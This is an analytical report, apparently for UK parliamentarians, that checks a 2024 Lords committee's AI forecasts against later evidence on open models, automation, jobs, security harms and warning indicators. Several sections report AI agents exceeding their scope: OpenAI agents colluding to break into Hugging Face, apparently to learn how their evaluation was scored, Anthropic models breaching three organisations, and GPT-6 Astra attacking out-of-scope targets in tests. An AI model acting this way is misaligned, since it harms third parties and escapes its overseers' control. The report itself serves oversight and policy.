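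Two other comparisons also found closed models ahead. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found in June 2026 that GLM-5.2, an open model, matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on that index, while the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the LessWrong forum, compared public and private benchmarks and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The post also warned that some companies that host open models may run them badly, which would exaggerate the gap. Even if the gap is two or eight months instead of Epoch's four, closed models are still ahead.

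The four-month lag may reassure members more than it should, because it also means that people can download a model without the developer's safeguards about four months after a closed model reaches the same level. Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, told the committee that the government would strongly support open models if they never got any better, but that he worried about the next generation. Open models have since improved a great deal. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored about 152 on Epoch's index in April 2026, roughly 26 points above GPT-4, the best-known closed model when the committee was taking evidence.

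Closed models seem to have a longer lead in cyber security. On 16 October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open model trailed by six to seven months on its index of cyber abilities. This index differs from the general one, so the result does not show that the overall gap is widening. Epoch has also found that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the best models within a year, which supports the committee's forecast about smaller models. The committee had thought some might even run on a smartphone, which would be harder.

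### Automation and jobs

The committee supported its forecast about automated model development with three pieces of research and commentary by people outside the large AI developers. The main evidence that the forecast came true is from a developer. Anthropic (September 2026) reported in a post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. Claude did this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude had led. The figure is therefore stronger evidence that automation is growing than that Claude leads a quarter of the work.

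An independent test by Kirgis and colleagues, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), had a more mixed outcome. It gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. This is still "some automation", so the forecast has held. The committee also expected fewer people to be involved in building models, and neither source settles whether that has happened.

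The forecast about jobs also held. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Other causes may explain part of this gap, and British figures may differ.

The committee had anticipated this problem in paragraph 64, which got much less attention than its conclusion about unemployment. It warned that automating tasks in some roles could make it harder for people to start a career, and would favour those with connections and money. It drew this from its own earlier inquiry into the creative industries. In their April 2024 reply to Stowell, ministers wrote that AI had "the potential to be a net creator of jobs". Unlike that claim, the committee's warning was specific enough to check, and so far it looks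 sound.

### Security harm so far

The committee expected the most immediate security risks over the three years to cause harm that was minor to moderate "rather than catastrophic". It did not mention "significant", the level between moderate and catastrophic on its scale. If AI helped criminals carry out a cyber attack that cost the country £3 billion, the harm would be worse than the committee expected but not catastrophic.

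It is hard to say whether harm has stayed within the expected levels, because there seems to be no official count of the harm people have caused with LLMs. Investigators might never learn, for example, that a gang used a chatbot to write the emails that got it into a company's network, and if they did, they would have to decide how much of the loss to blame on the chatbot.

The scale measures harm in deaths, casualties and pounds, so it also omits some of the harm the committee feared. The committee listed synthetic images of child sexual abuse among its four immediate risks, and its reasonable worst case was that the police would be unable to cope with the volume of illegal material. The three million sexualised images that Anneliese Dodds raised with ministers in May 2026 would barely register on the scale, because they killed nobody and had no obvious financial cost.

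The committee also concluded that the most immediate concerns came from AI making existing malicious activities easier, rather than from "qualitatively new risks". Much of the evidence since then fits this. On 29 October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Attackers have long studied security fixes to find the weaknesses they repair, so the model made an old technique cheaper.

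The incidents of July 2026 fit the committee's forecasts less well, because no criminal was involved. AI agents attacked organisations that nobody had told them to attack. In paragraph 113, the committee had listed loss of control among the ways LLMs might cause harm, but not among its four immediate risks.

### The agents in paragraph 133

The committee discussed agents most closely in its section on catastrophic risk. In paragraph 133, it described language model agents "navigating the internet semi-autonomously, performing sophisticated exploits", using payment systems and perhaps making compounding improvements to themselves. It wrote that recent research suggested these capabilities did not yet exist, but that their component parts were progressing and nobody could rule out sudden leaps.

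This was accurate in early 2024, and the sources were good. The committee cited the Alan Turing Institute and a 2023 study by Megan Kinniment and colleagues, from the group that later became METR. The study tested language model agents on realistic tasks, so on this point the committee relied on independent evidence rather than a developer's opinion.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face less than two and a half years after the committee published its report. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during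 cybersecurity tests*, July 2026).

Agents had therefore moved around computer networks and broken into real systems with little human direction, which is a large part of what paragraph 133 described. There is no sign that they also made compounding improvements to themselves. The attacks would have been much more dangerous if they had.

The attack on Hugging Face fell within the three years if they are counted from the report, but four days outside them if counted from the start of the inquiry. The breaches by Anthropic's models dated back to April 2026, which is within the three years whichever start date is used.

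Tests by the UK AI Security Institute also suggest that these abilities are growing quickly. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that recent models were ahead of the earlier trend on the institute's cyber tasks. In September the institute reported on a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's cyber safeguards switched off. According to *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026), the model attacked simulated targets outside its instructions in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Customers are unlikely to see such behaviour at that rate, since the safeguards were off and the targets were not real. The difference between the two models is more informative because both figures come from the same institute's tests.

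In a footnote, the committee repeated the government's own forecast that generative AI was unlikely to "fully automate" computer hacking by 2025. If Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign it detected in September 2025 is right, the hackers automated 80–90% of the operation. The forecast was therefore correct, but only because it included the word "fully".

The committee should have given a likelihood in paragraph 133. It had just written that catastrophic risks were "less likely" within three years, so most readers would have assumed that the agents were also more than three years away. The committee never claimed this, and its wording is defensible. But a minister would have learned little from the paragraph about when to strengthen the defences of British companies and public services.

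### The warning indicators

The warning indicators that the committee requested in paragraph 142 would have helped in checking its forecasts. It wanted the AI Safety Institute to publish them with an assessment of the engineering pathways to catastrophic risk. Dame Angela McLean had already told members that the institute's work included describing what might go wrong and how scientists would measure it.

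The government's reply of April 2024 did not address that request. Officials pointed to the institute's tests of models, to an international report on AI safety led by Yoshua Bengio, and to a government register of AI risks. They planned to consult that spring on the framework for assessing those risks, but did not promise to publish the register. They also wrote that every country would eventually need to legislate "once understanding of risk has matured", a point that would be hard to identify without indicators.

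No public document seems to match what the committee asked for. The latest item on UK Parliament's list of the inquiry's publications is a letter of 29 October 2024. Parliament dates the inquiry's end to 21 November 2024, the day of the Lords debate, in its record of the UK Government's reply. The institute may have classified indicators, or may have published similar work elsewhere under another name.

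The institute has met part of the request by measuring what models can do and how quickly they are improving. But an indicator also needs a threshold at which somebody has agreed to act. Without an official threshold, members could read that a model had attacked out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of simulated runs and not know whether the institute considered this alarming.

AI companies have set their own thresholds. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber security in its safety framework. This is a real warning indicator, and OpenAI announced that a model had reached it even though the news was unlikely to be good publicity. But OpenAI also wrote the definition, ran the tests and decided what should follow. Two and a half years after the committee called it naïve to rely on a few firms' voluntary commitments, the clearest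 public warning level was still part of such a commitment.

### What three quiet years prove

If no catastrophe happens before February 2027, the committee's forecast will have come true. That would be very weak evidence that the committee understood the danger better than people who were more worried.

Suppose one witness had told the committee in 2023 that there was a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe within three years, and another had said 20%. The cautious way to compare their forecasts is by the probability each gave to what actually happened. The first gave a 95% chance to three years without a catastrophe, and the second gave an 80% chance. The absence of a catastrophe therefore favours the first forecast by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2 to 1.

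A member who had trusted both witnesses equally should now put the odds at about 54 to 46 in favour of the 5% witness. It would take 18 such periods in a row, or 54 years without a catastrophe, for the odds to reach 20 to 1, and few people expect AI to stay the same for that long. A single catastrophe would favour the other witness by 0.20/0.05, or 4 to 1.

Years without a catastrophe count against extreme forecasts. If a third witness had put the chance of catastrophe at 90%, the outcome would favour the witness who said 5% by 9.5 to 1. The evidence is weak only when both forecasts are fairly low, as most serious ones were. The committee's own "not likely" is vague enough to cover a 50% risk, and three years without a catastrophe would favour a 5% forecast over a 50% one by less than 2 to 1.

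The same caution applies to correct forecasts on less frightening subjects. The committee thought it "unlikely" that open models would outclass closed ones, which on the intelligence analysts' scale means a chance of about 25–35%. It therefore gave a 65–75% chance that they would not, and they did not. A coin toss would have given that outcome a 50% chance, so the result favours the committee over the coin by only 1.3 to 1.5 to 1. Telling a good committee from a lucky one would take several dozen checkable forecasts, and the report has far fewer.

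Existential risk is an even worse test. Any committee that checks this forecast will find that it held, however great the risk was, because no committee would exist if an AI disaster had ended human life.

Members can learn more from earlier, smaller events for which worried and sceptical witnesses would have given very different forecasts. Suppose the sceptic had given a 5% chance, and the worried witness a 40% chance, that AI agents would break into an outside organisation without instructions by the end of 2026. These figures are invented, because the committee did not ask anyone for this forecast. The July attack would then favour the worried witness by 8 to 1, which easily outweighs the 1.2 to 1 in the sceptic's favour from the absence of a catastrophe.

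The sceptic could fairly reply that the attack did not lead to mass deaths or losses of tens of billions, so breaking into a company is still a long way from causing a catastrophe. That claim about consequences needs its own evidence.

### The forecast and the reasons for it

A forecast can be right even if the assessment behind it was wrong. An engineer might predict that an old bridge will stand for three more years because no lorry heavier than 20 tonnes uses the road. If 40-tonne lorries start crossing the bridge and it still stands after three years, the prediction was right, but the engineer should inspect the bridge again before predicting the same for the next three.

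The committee named three of the most plausible routes to catastrophe, each with something standing in the way:

| Route | What stood in the way in early 2024 | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical attack | Attackers would still need some expertise, materials and probably sophisticated facilities | Probably still a barrier, though Anthropic says one of its models can help well-resourced attackers |
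| Destructive cyber tools | Agents able to carry out sophisticated attacks did not yet exist | Largely gone |
| Failure of critical infrastructure | Organisations had not yet linked models to vital systems, and it was too early to do so | Hard to tell from public evidence |

The cyber route has changed most. In 2024 the committee could reason that a cyber catastrophe was unlikely because the necessary agents did not exist. By July 2026 agents were breaking into real organisations, so the same conclusion would need a different reason.

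There are some possible explanations. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses, and tens of billions of pounds is an enormous amount of damage for one attack to cause. METR also thought that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them. If that is why they caused limited harm, agents with a different goal might have done much more.

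The committee's reasoning about biological attacks has held up better. Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5 had not crossed its weapons threshold is consistent with it. But the company was judging its own product, and a model that helps well-resourced attackers has already lowered part of the barrier, because the committee thought attackers would lack expertise, among other things.

The ten-year forecast about existential risk has the same problem, although it is not due until 2034. The committee's strongest reason for thinking the danger distant was Stuart Russell's point that AI could not yet make and carry out long-term plans. METR's measurements come closest to testing this. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave GPT-4 a time horizon of about three and a half minutes, and in May METR gave Claude Mythos Preview one of at least 16 hours.

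Tasks that take a skilled person two days still require far less planning than a machine would need to overcome human resistance, and METR's tasks are tidier than the real world. Russell might reasonably say that the ability he described is still missing. But progress towards it has been fast, and the committee did not indicate in its forecast how much progress would change its view.
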